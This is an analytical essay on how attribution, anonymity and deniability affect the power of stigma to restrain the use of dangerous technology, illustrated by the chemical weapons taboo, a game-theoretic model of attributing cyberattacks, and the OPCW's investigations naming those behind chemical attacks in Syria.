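# Anonymity, leaks and attribution: when can stigma restrain those who release dangerous technology?

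## How stigma restrains and why it needs a known culprit

Stigma is lasting social discredit that attaches to an actor because of what it did or is. Along with law and force, it is one way societies restrain people from using or spreading dangerous technology. A government that gasses a town risks becoming an outcast among governments, and an engineer who publishes a dangerous tool risks the contempt of other engineers. Stigma takes little effort to impose and needs no court, so people tend to rely on it where the law is weak or the police cannot reach. But it needs a known culprit, so an actor who stays hidden, or who can deny the act convincingly enough, may escape it. How much restraint then remains is an open question for chemical weapons, stolen hacking tools and the files that hold AI models.

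Stigma is disgrace that leads people to shun someone for what they did, and it can outlast formal punishment. For example, a town may refuse to hire an accountant who stole from clients, even years after the prison sentence ended. A taboo is a prohibition so strong that most actors reject the act without weighing its costs and benefits, and condemn whoever commits it. Few families would consider eating their dog to save money, however short of it they were. Attribution means using evidence to identify who is responsible for an act, as when a parent matches the crayon on the wall to the crayon in one child's pocket.

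Anonymity means that the audience does not know who acted, as with an unsigned note left under a windscreen wiper. Deniability means that there is a suspect, but one who can dispute the evidence well enough for others to decline to act on it. For example, a colleague whose mug was found beside an empty cake tin can point out that anybody might have borrowed the mug, and the rest of the office drops the matter despite its suspicions.

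### The stigma on chemical weapons

Poison gas is the usual example of a stigmatised weapon. In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price (1995) asked why this technology, among countless innovations in weaponry, carries "the stigma of moral illegitimacy". In *The World's Red Line*, written for general readers, Price (2013) explains that military uselessness, fear of retaliation and exceptional cruelty are only partial explanations. During the Second World War, the American general Alden Waitt called gas the most promising weapon against Japanese cave defences. In many wars only one side had gas and still did not use it, which fear of retaliation in kind cannot explain. Veterans did not agree that gas was worse than the alternatives. The strategist B.H. Liddell Hart, who was gassed in the First World War, later recommended it as more humane than conventional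 arms, and the American Legion, the veterans' organisation, took a similar view in 1926.

Price's explanation relies heavily on accident. Delegates to the Hague peace conference of 1899 wanted some agreement to show for their efforts, and they banned shells that spread asphyxiating gases. No army yet had such shells, so the delegates gave up little. The American delegation refused to join the ban, and one of its members complained of a disposition "to attach odium" to its position, so opposing the ban already brought some discredit before anyone had fired a gas shell. The armies of the First World War still used gas on a massive scale. But because of the earlier ban, any use of gas caused controversy, even against soldiers, whereas other weapons drew special outrage only for certain uses, such as attacks on civilians or the shipwrecked. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then widened the prohibition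 beyond shells.

Germany never used gas against Allied troops or cities in the Second World War. Price thinks this was largely because it feared retaliation. Whatever the cause, this restraint strengthened the taboo on chemical weapons. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, a speaker said that chemical weapons must be reprehensible since even Hitler had not used them, and nobody present knew why he had not. Diplomats had once feared that chemical weapons would become a tool of strong states, but by the time governments agreed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, the weapons were coming to be seen as the mark of a pariah state.

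In this history, stigma attaches first to a class of weapon and only then to whoever uses it. Survey evidence suggests that the class matters in its own right. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 1,046 American adults judged military strikes that varied randomly in expected civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. Expected deaths affected opinion most, but weapon type mattered even when deaths and effectiveness were held constant. Respondents liked cyberattacks best, then conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They often preferred a deadlier or less effective strike with a weapon they tolerated to a better one with a weapon they abhorred.

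Stigma attaches to the user of such a weapon only if the audience knows who used it. In *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished between the discredited person, whose fault is already known or visible, and the discreditable person, whose fault the people present neither know about nor can perceive. An accountant who stole in one town and moves to another is discreditable there until someone tells people about the thefts. Attribution likewise turns an unidentified user of a weapon from discreditable to discredited.

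Goffman described stigma as a relationship between an attribute and what people expect of somebody, so an attribute that stigmatizes one person may be ordinary in another. His example is a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder before entering a public library because he feared that acquaintances would see him, a worry a middle-class boy would not have had. Exposure therefore hurts someone only if the people who learn of it disapprove. Goffman also observed that some people carry a stigma without being troubled by it, because their own beliefs insulate them. A hacker who publishes a dangerous file has little to fear from being named if the only people whose opinion matters to him approve.

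### Four steps from the act to the blame

A violation is penalised only if somebody notices the act, somebody recognises it as a violation, investigators identify the actor, and the audience accepts their findings. Failure at any one of these steps is enough to protect the violator, and there are real cases of each kind of failure.

The Stuxnet worm, which disrupted the Iranian nuclear facility at Natanz, went unnoticed for more than a year. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that the Iranians blamed their failing centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. Nobody could condemn the attack until European security researchers found the worm.

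American use of tear gas in Vietnam was publicly known, but its legal status was disputed. The United States denied that the Geneva Protocol covered non-toxic gases, while a 1969 United Nations resolution took the opposite view, according to the political scientists Tezcür and Horschig in their history of chemical attacks. Allison and colleagues argue that using riot-control agents against enemy soldiers today probably would not shock many Americans, whose police may lawfully use the same agents at home, even though it violates the Chemical Weapons Convention. A violation is easier to recognize when a rule bans something outright than when the rule depends on intent. In 2013, a reader of the political science blog Duck of Minerva used this difference to explain why governments had reacted so much more sharply to gas in Syria than to the killing of civilians by other means, which breaks the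 rules only if it can be shown to be deliberate.

The US Department of Defense suspected the wrong culprit in 1998, when it discovered intrusions into its networks that came through Abu Dhabi. It suspected Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Identifying the culprit was a problem again in 2023, when the weights of Meta's AI language model LLaMA (the numbers it had learned in training) leaked in a file that anyone could copy.

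The fourth step is easy to forget because investigators tend to think their work is done once they reach a conclusion. After the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, the Russian leadership denied that there had been an attack and affirmed its opposition to chemical weapons. Half of Russians were sceptical that anybody had poisoned him, according to an article republished by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), so they saw no culprit to blame, however good the toxicology was.

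A violator faces blame only if all four steps succeed, so their chances multiply. Suppose an audience notices nine violations in ten, recognises eight in ten of those, traces seven in ten of the ones it recognises and accepts six in ten of the resulting findings. A violator then faces blame only about 30% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), even though each step succeeds more often than not. If any one step always fails, violators never face blame.

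### When the penalty outweighs the gain

Let B be the gain from violating, S the cost of the stigma, and p the chance of being blamed if guilty. A first guess at the condition for restraint would be that p × S must exceed B. That leaves out the innocent. An actor who behaves well may get the blame anyway, with some probability q, and so cannot count freedom from stigma as the sure reward of good behaviour. Violating is worth B − pS on average. Refraining is worth −qS. Refraining is the better choice only if

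(p − q) × S > B.

With B = 10, S = 100 and p = 0.3 (the figure from the four steps), the tipping point is q = 0.2. If the innocent are blamed one time in twenty (q = 0.05), the left side is 0.25 × 100 = 25, which is above 10, so restraint holds. If they are blamed one time in four (q = 0.25), the left side falls to 0.05 × 100 = 5 and restraint fails, even though the guilty are as likely to suffer as before and the disgrace is as severe.

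Stigma therefore restrains an actor through the difference that its behaviour makes to its reputation. Campaigners who try to deter violations by accusing more freely can weaken this restraint. Suppose that looser standards of proof raise p from 0.3 to 0.5 but also raise q from 0.05 to 0.42. The audience now blames more of the guilty, but the left side falls from 25 to 8. An actor with a bad reputation is always in this position. If everyone will suspect it whatever it does, stigma gives it little reason to forgo the gain.

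### Several suspects and one noisy signal

So far p and q have been fixed numbers, but in practice they depend on who else is under suspicion. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky built a model of this dependence with cyberattacks in mind.

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker, determined by chance, gets an opportunity to strike. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain, and it decides whether to strike. The defender does not see this decision but receives a signal, which is either a "null signal" that looks like business as usual or one of several alarms, each of which implicates an attacker more or less strongly. The signal can mislead in three ways: a false alarm occurs when nobody attacked, a detection failure occurs when a real attack produces the null signal, and a misidentification occurs when the signal points to the wrong attacker.

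The defender then works out the probability that each suspect is guilty, given the signal and how often each tends to attack, and decides whether to retaliate. Hitting the guilty party brings a benefit y, which is less than 1. Hitting an innocent one brings the same benefit minus 1. The defender therefore retaliates only when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is one quarter, it has to be more than 75 percent sure.

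Attackers foresee all this. Attacker i strikes if its gain exceeds the threshold

x* = Σ (π_i(s) − π_0(s)) × r_i(s),

where the sum runs over the possible signals s, π_i(s) is the probability of signal s if i attacks, π_0(s) is its probability if nobody does, and r_i(s) is the probability that the defender answers s by retaliating against i. In words, the threshold is the increase in the chance of retaliation that the attack itself brings about. It is the same condition as (p − q) × S against B, with the cost of retaliation set at 1. There is one difference. In the model q covers only false alarms, because an attacker with an opportunity knows that nobody else has one at that moment. Where somebody else may well commit the same act anyway, as when dozens of people hold a copy of the same secret, q also has to include the risk of taking the blame for them.

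The main result is that one attacker's aggression protects the others. Suppose a defender needs to be 60 percent sure of an attacker's guilt before retaliating, and has evidence that fits attacker A twice as well as attacker B. If A and B are equally aggressive, the probability that A is guilty is two thirds, and the defender retaliates. If B starts attacking three times as often, the same evidence gives a probability of only 40 percent, and A is safe. A therefore attacks more, and so does every other potential attacker, because suspicion has shifted from all of them to B. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga said of the United States that "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia." Some attackers deliberately shift suspicion onto others. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used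 North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. The model predicts this choice of disguise, since an aggressive and easily recognised attacker is the most useful one to imitate.

Baliga and colleagues show that whether better attribution is worth having depends on which error it removes.

| Change in the defender's information | Attacks | Reason |
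|---|---|---|
| It catches more attacks and always names the right attacker | Fall | Retaliation rises at no added risk to the innocent |
| It no longer sees attacks that it could never pin firmly on their author | Fall | The remaining alarms point more clearly to somebody |
| It suffers fewer false alarms | Fall | Each alarm counts for more |
| It detects more attacks, and identifies them as well as before | Fall | The effect equals that of fewer false alarms |
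| It detects more attacks, but ones whose authors are hard to tell apart | Can rise | The new cases muddy alarms that used to trigger retaliation |
| It refines an alarm that was already strong enough to trigger retaliation | Can rise | The weaker version of the alarm loses its force |

Numerical examples help explain the surprising effects of the last two kinds of improvement. In the first example, Iran is the defender and must be 75 percent sure who attacked before it acts. Israel attacks on four fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on half. Two thirds of Israeli attacks and one third of Saudi attacks produce alarm 1. At these rates, the probability that Israel caused an alarm 1 is 76 percent, just enough for Iran to act. Another third of Saudi attacks produce alarm 2, which nothing else produces. The remaining third of each country's attacks go undetected. Iran then buys better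 sensors, which detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss but register them as alarm 2. The probability that Saudi Arabia caused an alarm 2 falls to 38 percent, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia no longer faces consequences and attacks at every opportunity. With more Saudi attacks, the probability that Israel caused an alarm 1 falls to 62 percent. Iran stops acting on that alarm too, so Israel also attacks at every opportunity, and Iran deters no attacks even though it detects more of them.

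The second example needs only one suspect, North Korea, which attacks on a quarter of its opportunities. When American analysts see an apparent attack from North Korean servers, the United States retaliates two times in three. The analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, and find it in a quarter of the attacks. The code proves North Korea's guilt, but its absence now suggests a false alarm, and in those cases the United States retaliates only one time in three. North Korea's rate of attack rises from a quarter to a third. The result probably carries over to disgrace. An audience that has learned to expect conclusive proof, such as a hidden watermark that identifies whose copy of a file leaked, may start to treat circumstantial evidence as a sign of innocence when that proof is missing.

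### Condemnation by many

Retaliation by a single defender is a poor model of public disgrace, partly because condemnation is much less risky. A government can retract a statement that blames the wrong country, but bombing the wrong country starts a war. Audiences will therefore assign blame on weaker evidence than generals would, which raises both p and q. In the model, a defender who is more willing to retaliate deters more if the retaliation is as severe as before, but a statement is usually less severe. Baliga and colleagues find that a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but that a milder one can weaken it, because a defender in doubt will use the mild option in cases where it would otherwise have used the strong one. If governments treat a joint condemnation as a substitute for sanctions, the violator may be better off.

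Condemnation also comes from an audience whose members reach their own verdicts. Each member adds to the penalty the difference between its chance of blaming the actor if guilty and its chance of blaming the actor if innocent, multiplied by how much its disapproval hurts. Suppose a government's enemies, allies and undecided neighbours account for 40, 40 and 20 of a possible 100 units of disgrace. The enemies will blame it with a probability of 0.95 if it is guilty and 0.9 if it is innocent, which contributes 2. The allies will blame it with a probability of 0.05 if it is guilty and never if it is innocent, which also contributes 2. The neighbours, at 0.6 and 0.1, contribute 10. The total of 14 still exceeds a gain of 10, but most of it comes from the neighbours, who are open to evidence. A campaign of denial can also achieve the most by targeting them.

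Disgrace has an advantage over retaliation in that it can come long after the act. Few states would bomb another over a ten-year-old intrusion, but a discreditable person can be exposed at any time and has to live with that prospect. Stigma is weaker in another respect. The model assumes that the defender wants to retaliate once it knows who is guilty, but the audience may not be willing to condemn the culprit, since nobody in particular has that job and each member can leave it to the others. Price observes that taboos survive violations only if someone upholds them.

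### Conscience without an audience

Much of this calculation will seem irrelevant to anyone who takes the word taboo seriously. People who hold a taboo do not calculate. They would not use nerve gas even in secret, so it should matter little whether anyone can catch them. Goffman gives this objection some support. He thought that most people who bear a stigma share the standards of those who look down on them, so a person can feel shame even "when only he and a mirror are about".

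Adding one term to the condition accounts for this. Let C be the penalty that an actor's own conscience imposes, whether or not anyone sees the act. Restraint now requires (p − q) × S + C > B. In the failed example above, with q at 0.25, disgrace accounted for 5 of the 10 units needed, so a C above 5 is enough to restrain the actor. If C is above 10, anonymity makes no difference. The dispute is therefore about how many people have a large C. Asking them does not settle it, because those who sincerely oppose a weapon and those who only fear disapproval give the same answer.

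Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, avoided this difficulty with a list experiment, in which researchers split respondents at random into two groups. People in one group read a short list of harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the other group do the same with a list that adds one sensitive statement, in this case support for the use of chemical weapons. Because the groups are random, a gap between their average counts can be attributed to the added statement. If the first group averaged 2.00 and the second 2.25, about a quarter of the second group must have agreed with the sensitive statement, though nobody could tell which individuals had. The difference between that share and the share who express support when asked directly is the proportion who hide their view.

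Across three such experiments, Blair and colleagues found that between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misstate their view of chemical weapons when asked directly. They wrote in a summary for general readers that about a quarter of the public supports using these weapons in war, about 10 percent openly and about 15 percent only in private.

These results partly support the objection. About three quarters of respondents rejected chemical weapons when they could answer honestly without consequences, as we would expect if the taboo were internalised. But three in five of those willing to see the weapons used kept quiet about it, apparently because of what others would think. Fear of disapproval thus seems to have affected people whom conscience had not restrained. The evidence is limited because it concerns the embarrassment of stating an opinion, which is very different from the disgrace of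 an attack, and because the respondents, unlike a general losing a battle, had nothing to gain from chemical weapons. Blair and colleagues also suspect that a shock on the scale of the September 11 attacks could shrink the majority who sincerely oppose these weapons.

When most people sincerely accept a norm, how well that protects it depends on how many people it takes to violate it. Chemical warfare requires chemists, pilots and officers, any of whom may refuse to take part or reveal the plan, whereas one person can publish a file. If a hundred people hold a copy and each has a 1 percent chance of being someone whose conscience wouldn't stop them from publishing it, there is about a 63 percent chance that the group contains at least one such person. Only the threat of an external penalty could restrain that person, and the penalty depends on their being identified.

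### Known users who went unpunished

In some cases it was fairly clear who was responsible, yet little followed. Tezcür and Horschig examined chemical attacks since the early twentieth century, including those in interwar colonial wars and Middle Eastern civil wars, and asked when third parties emphatically punished the users. They conclude that the norm against chemical weapons was never universal, because outsiders ranked victims and responded weakly and inconsistently to attacks on groups they placed outside the civilised order. Spain gassed the people of the Rif, in northern Morocco, in the 1920s, and in 2007 its parliament rejected a bill that would have acknowledged this and opened the way to compensation. Tezcür and Horschig also point to credible allegations that Sudan used chemical weapons in Darfur in 2016, which drew no international reaction.

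Iraq is the most instructive case. Its forces used gas against Iranians in the 1980s and then against Iraqi Kurds, and governments mostly ignored it. The Reagan administration played it down. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, calls the reaction tepid and finds it consistent with an older pattern in which industrial states avoided using gas on each other but quietly tolerated its use elsewhere. In the condition's terms, the chance of attribution (p) was high but the stigma (S) was small. Even with perfect attribution (p = 1, q = 0), a stigma of 8 is not enough to offset a gain of 10.

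It is harder to say why S was small. Iraq's victims were Iranians and Kurds, which fits the thesis of Tezcür and Horschig. But Iraq was also fighting a government that Washington wanted to contain, and an alliance of convenience would have muted the criticism whoever the victims were. Charli Carpenter, in the Duck of Minerva post that prompted the reader's comment about intent, raised a third possibility, that strong states most vigorously enforce the rules that protect them, and gas alarms them because the weak can use it. These accounts differ over motive, but they all attribute the failure to the audience, so better forensic evidence could not have fixed it.

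Price does not think such failures show that the taboo is hollow. He argues that a norm can survive violations, and that we should watch how violators justify themselves and how others respond. *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, an online teaching text, likewise notes that the Geneva Protocol failed to prevent several chemical attacks, but that governments came together after each one to renew their commitment to it. The Convention of 1993 followed Iraq's chemical attacks. The accused also behave differently now. Germany readily admitted to using gas in the First World War and argued that it was more humane than other weapons, whereas in 2013 both sides in Syria, the leading modern test of the taboo, denied having used it.

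## How investigators named those behind chemical attacks in Syria

Both sides in Syria denied using gas, so outsiders who wanted to condemn the culprit needed someone with the authority to identify it, and at first nobody had that authority. In 2013 a United Nations team under the Swedish expert Åke Sellström investigated the first reported attacks, but its mandate covered only whether anyone had used chemical weapons. Governments took two more years to create a body that could name a culprit, and they had to create another after Russia put an end to the first.

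### Who was allowed to name a culprit

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, which brought later attacks there within the OPCW's remit. When reports of chlorine attacks multiplied in April 2014, its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, used his own authority to create a Fact-Finding Mission (FFM). According to Al-Bab's *To Blame or Not to Blame?*, the mission produced 17 reports between June 2014 and March 2019, covering a small proportion of the alleged attacks. Like Sellström's team, it could say only whether somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. In 2017, for example, it found that the nerve agent sarin, or a similar substance, had killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun on 4 April, but it could not say who had released it.

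In August 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) of the UN and the OPCW to identify the people, groups or governments behind chemical attacks in Syria. The JIM could examine only attacks that the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had already confirmed or judged likely. It took up eleven cases and named a culprit in six. *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, by the arms control researcher John Hart, lists those six. The JIM held the Syrian government responsible for chlorine attacks at Talmenes in 2014 and at Qmenas and Sarmin in 2015, and for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. It blamed Islamic State for attacks with sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, at Marea in August 2015 and Umm Hawsh in September 2016.

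Russia, the Syrian government's ally, let the Council renew the JIM in 2016, although its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, insisted that nobody should use it to criticise the Syrian government. In November 2017, weeks after the JIM blamed the government for the Khan Shaykhun attack, Russia vetoed a further renewal. In April 2018, days after a suspected chemical attack on Douma, near Damascus, it also vetoed an American proposal for a replacement.

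Governments that wanted to keep naming culprits took the matter to the OPCW's Conference, where each member has one vote and none has a veto. On 27 June 2018, the Conference voted by a majority of more than two thirds to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW then created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which started work in June 2019.

According to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the IIT may investigate an attack only if the FFM has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and the JIM reached no conclusion about it. The IIT cannot force anyone to hand over evidence. It is not a court, so it cannot convict individuals, and only the OPCW's governing bodies can rule that a state has broken the Convention. It establishes facts to the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information.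 Fact-finding commissions commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. The IIT passes its files to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. When the first report came out, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias told governments that any further action was up to them and the UN (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette).

### Ltamenah, March 2017

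The OPCW (2020) published the first report on 8 April 2020. It covered three attacks within a week on Ltamenah, a rebel-held town in Hama province. Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* quotes the findings. At about 6 a.m. on 24 March 2017, a Syrian Su-22 jet from Shayrat airbase dropped an M4000 sarin bomb on the south of the town, affecting at least 16 people. The next afternoon, a Syrian helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a cylinder through the hospital roof, where it released chlorine and affected at least 30 people. At about 6 a.m. on 30 March, an Su-22 from the same brigade as the first dropped another M4000 sarin bomb, affecting at least 60 people.

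The chemical evidence depended on how Syria made its sarin. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* describes a binary process, in which the ingredients stay apart until shortly before use. Methylphosphonyl difluoride, or DF, reacts with isopropyl alcohol to form sarin, and hexamine neutralizes the acid this produces. Syria's method of making DF also left an impurity, phosphorus hexafluoride.

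Investigators can use an impurity to trace a chemical's source only if they have a sample of known origin to compare it with. The OPCW had kept samples of DF from the declared stockpile that Syria gave up after joining the Convention. The JIM found the impurity both in those samples and in material from Khan Shaykhun, and came to regard it as a marker of Syrian production. The IIT then compared remains of the bomb dropped on 30 March with the stockpile and found a strong correlation.

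The impurity alone shows only how someone made the sarin, and another producer who copied the process might have left the same impurity. The other evidence makes such copying implausible. The Syrian military had M4000 bombs, and flight data tied its aircraft to the attacks, so an impostor would have needed the government's recipe, its bombs and a jet to drop them from.

The IIT also considered whether rebels could have obtained the government's sarin. Syrian officials had made this difficult to argue by insisting that their stockpile had always been under their full control. Another theory was that armed groups had collected fragments of sarin bombs from a government testing range and planted them. But the range had no such fragments, because the chemical munitions tested there had contained sulphur mustard.

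On 21 March, three days before the first attack, officers in the branch that stored and filled chemical weapons received an order to "prepare items for use in the defence of Hama". The IIT reasoned that attacks of such strategic importance happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces. This part of the case is weaker than the chemical evidence, because it relies on how the Syrian army normally worked rather than on a recovered order for these attacks. The Syrian government did not answer the team's questions, and the team drew no inference from this. After publication, the foreign ministry called the report "misleading" and rejected it "in form and content".

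### Kafr Zeita, October 2016

Chlorine has no recipe that a laboratory can trace, so in its latest case, at Kafr Zeita, the IIT had to rely on a damaged gas cylinder. Rebels held Kafr Zeita, about 30 kilometres north of Hama, in the autumn of 2016, and a rebel offensive had come within 13 kilometres of the government's airbase at Hama. The team investigated from March 2024 to December 2025 and assessed 53 witness statements, data from 13 samples and more than 15,600 files.

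Witnesses recalled that spotters, who tracked aircraft and pilots' radio traffic, warned of an approaching helicopter shortly after the sunset prayer on 1 October. People in a valley outside the town, where rebel groups used caves as command posts, heard it overhead and then an impact, but not the loud explosion of an ordinary barrel bomb. Witnesses described a smell like chlorine cleaning products, and at least 14 people described a dark yellow cloud. The first alert on social media appeared at 19:17. Casualties began to arrive at a hospital in another cave about 300 metres away. Nobody died, but the OPCW counted 35 named people as injured and dozens more as affected.

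Two toxicologists who read anonymized witness accounts judged them consistent with an irritant gas such as chlorine. However, witnesses remembered the setting sun lighting up the cloud, when the sun had set at 18:16, at least 44 minutes before the attack. Witnesses often misremember such details, but the discrepancy is a reason to give more weight to the physical evidence.

Photographs from the next morning show a yellow gas cylinder, about 1.4 metres long, lying in the valley. The OPCW has held it since April 2017. Laboratories found about seven times as much chloride in the rust on its neck as in the rust on its body, as expected if chlorine had streamed out of the top. Paint near the neck contained 21 times as much of a compound that forms when reactive chlorine attacks this type of paint. The stump of the brass valve was red-brown in the photographs, because chlorine gas strips zinc from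 brass and leaves copper behind. In a forensic laboratory's tests, chlorine gas turned brass the same colour within 30 minutes, while bleach turned it black-green and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly.

The markings stamped on the cylinder, which include the formula for chlorine, turned out to matter less. The OPCW (2026) explained in a correction dated 31 March 2026 that such cylinders have multiple uses and that the markings are not intended to show this one's origin or contents.

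The government of Bashar al-Assad had long said that rebels staged chemical attacks to discredit it. In Kafr Zeita, rebels could have planted a cylinder from an earlier chlorine attack, or planted an empty commercial one and used actors as victims. The cylinder's brass had a red-brown surface, which counts against the first possibility. After a later attack, at Saraqib, corrosion had covered the same kind of surface within 14 days, and the investigators knew of no chlorine attack near Kafr Zeita recent enough to have supplied a cylinder. To fake an attack with an empty cylinder, the rebels would have had to crush and rupture it without leaving any trace of explosives, then apply several chemicals in the right gradients. The investigators found no sign that anybody had done this.

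A ballistics expert simulated impacts on rocky ground and found that, to cause the damage, the cylinder must have struck nose first at about 120 metres per second. The sides of the valley are at most 30 metres high, and an object that falls 30 metres reaches only about 24 metres per second (v = √(2gh), with g = 9.8), so pushing the cylinder over the edge could not have caused the damage. The cylinder was also too large for any artillery known in the war, and it had no rocket motor.

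A second expert simulated more than 40,000 drops from aircraft. A slow helicopter would have produced the right impact from a height of about 800 metres, and a fast one from about 550. An aeroplane could have produced it only by flying unusually slowly, no higher than 150 metres, along a path that did not match what witnesses described. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter.

The IIT also argued from the cylinder's metal cradle that the attack was not staged. The cradle had three fins to make the cylinder fall nose first, and this was the first known use of a design that later became standard in the government's chlorine attacks. Forgers who wanted to frame the government would have copied a weapon it already used, and could hardly have guessed which one it would adopt next. This argument is persuasive to anyone who accepts that the later attacks were genuine, but someone who believes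 that rebels staged all of them can reply that the same forgers kept using their own design.

The team still had to find out whose helicopter it was. The size of the munition suggested an Mi-8 or Mi-17, a transport type. The team mapped 13 airbases within range. Rebels held six but had no crewed aircraft, and Aleppo's airport was too close to the front. Satellite images showed helicopters of this type at four of the remaining six. At least five spotters identified one of the four, Hama, as the source of the attack. The Syrian air force had assigned several of its helicopters there to the Tiger Forces, an elite unit that was fighting the rebel advance.

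Russia also flew such helicopters in Syria and shared control of the airspace over Kafr Zeita. The IIT cleared Russia because it found no information pointing to any operator other than the Syrian air force. This reasoning is weaker than positive proof, but the conclusion fits three other cases in which the team traced similar cylinders to Syrian helicopters. The team also received recordings, supposedly of the pilot talking to Hama, but could not authenticate them.

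Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor became the first Syrian government to cooperate with an IIT investigation. In September 2025 officials handed over documents, including flight records from Hama for the day of the attack. The records list no matching flight. Experts told the team that the old air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its official log. This is plausible, but the team would have treated a logged helicopter takeoff at seven as strong confirmation, so the missing entry must count at least slightly against its conclusion. The gap does make the records look genuine, since a new government that wanted to frame its predecessor would have added the flight. Security and logistical problems kept the investigators from visiting Kafr Zeita, and they judged that little evidence would have survived there.

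### The five reports

The IIT has published five reports, which cover seven attacks.

| Date of report | Place and date of attack | Agent | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin on 24 and 30 March, chlorine on 25 March | Syrian air force |
| 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |
| 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |
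| 22 February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |

The team concluded that Islamic State had fired the sulphur mustard at Marea from artillery while trying to capture the town. The JIM had investigated an earlier attack there, which took place eleven days before this one.

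### Why the attacks left evidence of their authors

A bomb leaves a crater, fragments and victims, and victims of a nerve agent carry traces of it in their bodies. After the Khan Shaykhun attack, Hart recounts, the FFM attended autopsies in a neighbouring country and used DNA to match samples others had collected in the town to survivors it had interviewed. The use of aircraft narrowed the list of suspects because the rebels had none. The use of sarin narrowed it further because few organisations can make it and the production method leaves impurities.

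By contrast, many people can obtain chlorine. Water treatment plants and makers of plastics, paints and medicines use it, and merchants sell it in cylinders much like the one at Kafr Zeita. Chemical analysis could show that the gas had harmed people there, but not who had released it. The attribution depended on evidence that the cylinder had fallen from a great height, which ruled out anyone without an aircraft. If somebody had driven the same cylinder into the valley at night and opened the valve, the chemical evidence would have been much the same, and each side could have blamed the other. The Syrian government could therefore have denied responsibility much more plausibly, but only by giving up the ability to strike behind rebel lines from the air.

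Islamic State had no air force, so investigators could not identify it in this way. But if they know which direction a shell came from, they can often tell from the front line who held the ground there. Sulphur mustard can also contain traces of how it was made. Researchers who studied its use in Iraq and Syria analysed breakdown products of the impurities left by one production method, the Levinstein process. Such clues are not always enough, and the JIM closed five of its eleven cases without naming anyone.

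### The challenges to the findings

Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior official at the Russian foreign ministry, complained in 2017 that the JIM had investigated Khan Shaykhun mostly from The Hague and New York, even though UN security staff had confirmed that the town was safe to visit. The OPCW publicly explained why the FFM had not gone there either. The mission had reason to be cautious, because its convoy had been attacked in May 2014 when it tried to reach Kafr Zeita with assurances from both sides. The Syrian government later kept the IIT out of the country until 2024, so it was partly to blame for the lack of site visits.

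Because investigators stayed away, other people collected many of their samples. Russia objected that this broke the chain of custody, the documented record of who has handled the evidence. The OPCW replied that it checks such samples against photographs, file metadata and witness accounts, and relies on how well all the evidence fits together, not on any single item. Russia's objection is weaker for Khan Shaykhun, because OPCW laboratories also found sarin and hexamine in samples that the Syrian government supplied.

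The chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita landed beside two ventilation openings of a cave system that a rebel group was using. Chlorine is heavier than air and sinks, and the air that evening was almost still, so an attacker who wanted to drive fighters out of the caves would have had good reason to choose it. This weakens the argument, made by Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, that using chemical weapons in such an open valley would have been militarily futile.

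Critics also questioned the IIT's legitimacy. A document circulated by the United Nations (2020) described the team as something Western countries had imposed on the OPCW, in breach of the Convention and its principle of consensus, and called its first findings "entirely predictable". Under the Convention, members should seek consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough when they cannot reach it, and the 2018 vote exceeded that majority. The charge of bias is harder to settle. The team's later naming of Islamic State proves little about its independence, since Western governments had no wish to protect the group. The detailed chemistry and ballistics it published are better evidence, because outside experts can check much of the reasoning, although the witness statements remain confidential.

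The most damaging criticism came from within the OPCW and concerned Douma. Dozens of people reportedly died there on 7 April 2018, and the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response a week later. In March 2019 the FFM found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Two months later an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. He had examined the two gas cylinders from the scene, one found on a roof and one on a bed, and thought it more likely that they had been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

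The OPCW answered that Henderson had not been a member of the FFM and had written his assessment without authorisation and with incomplete information. The FFM had consulted three outside experts, whose analyses supported the view that the cylinders had fallen from above.

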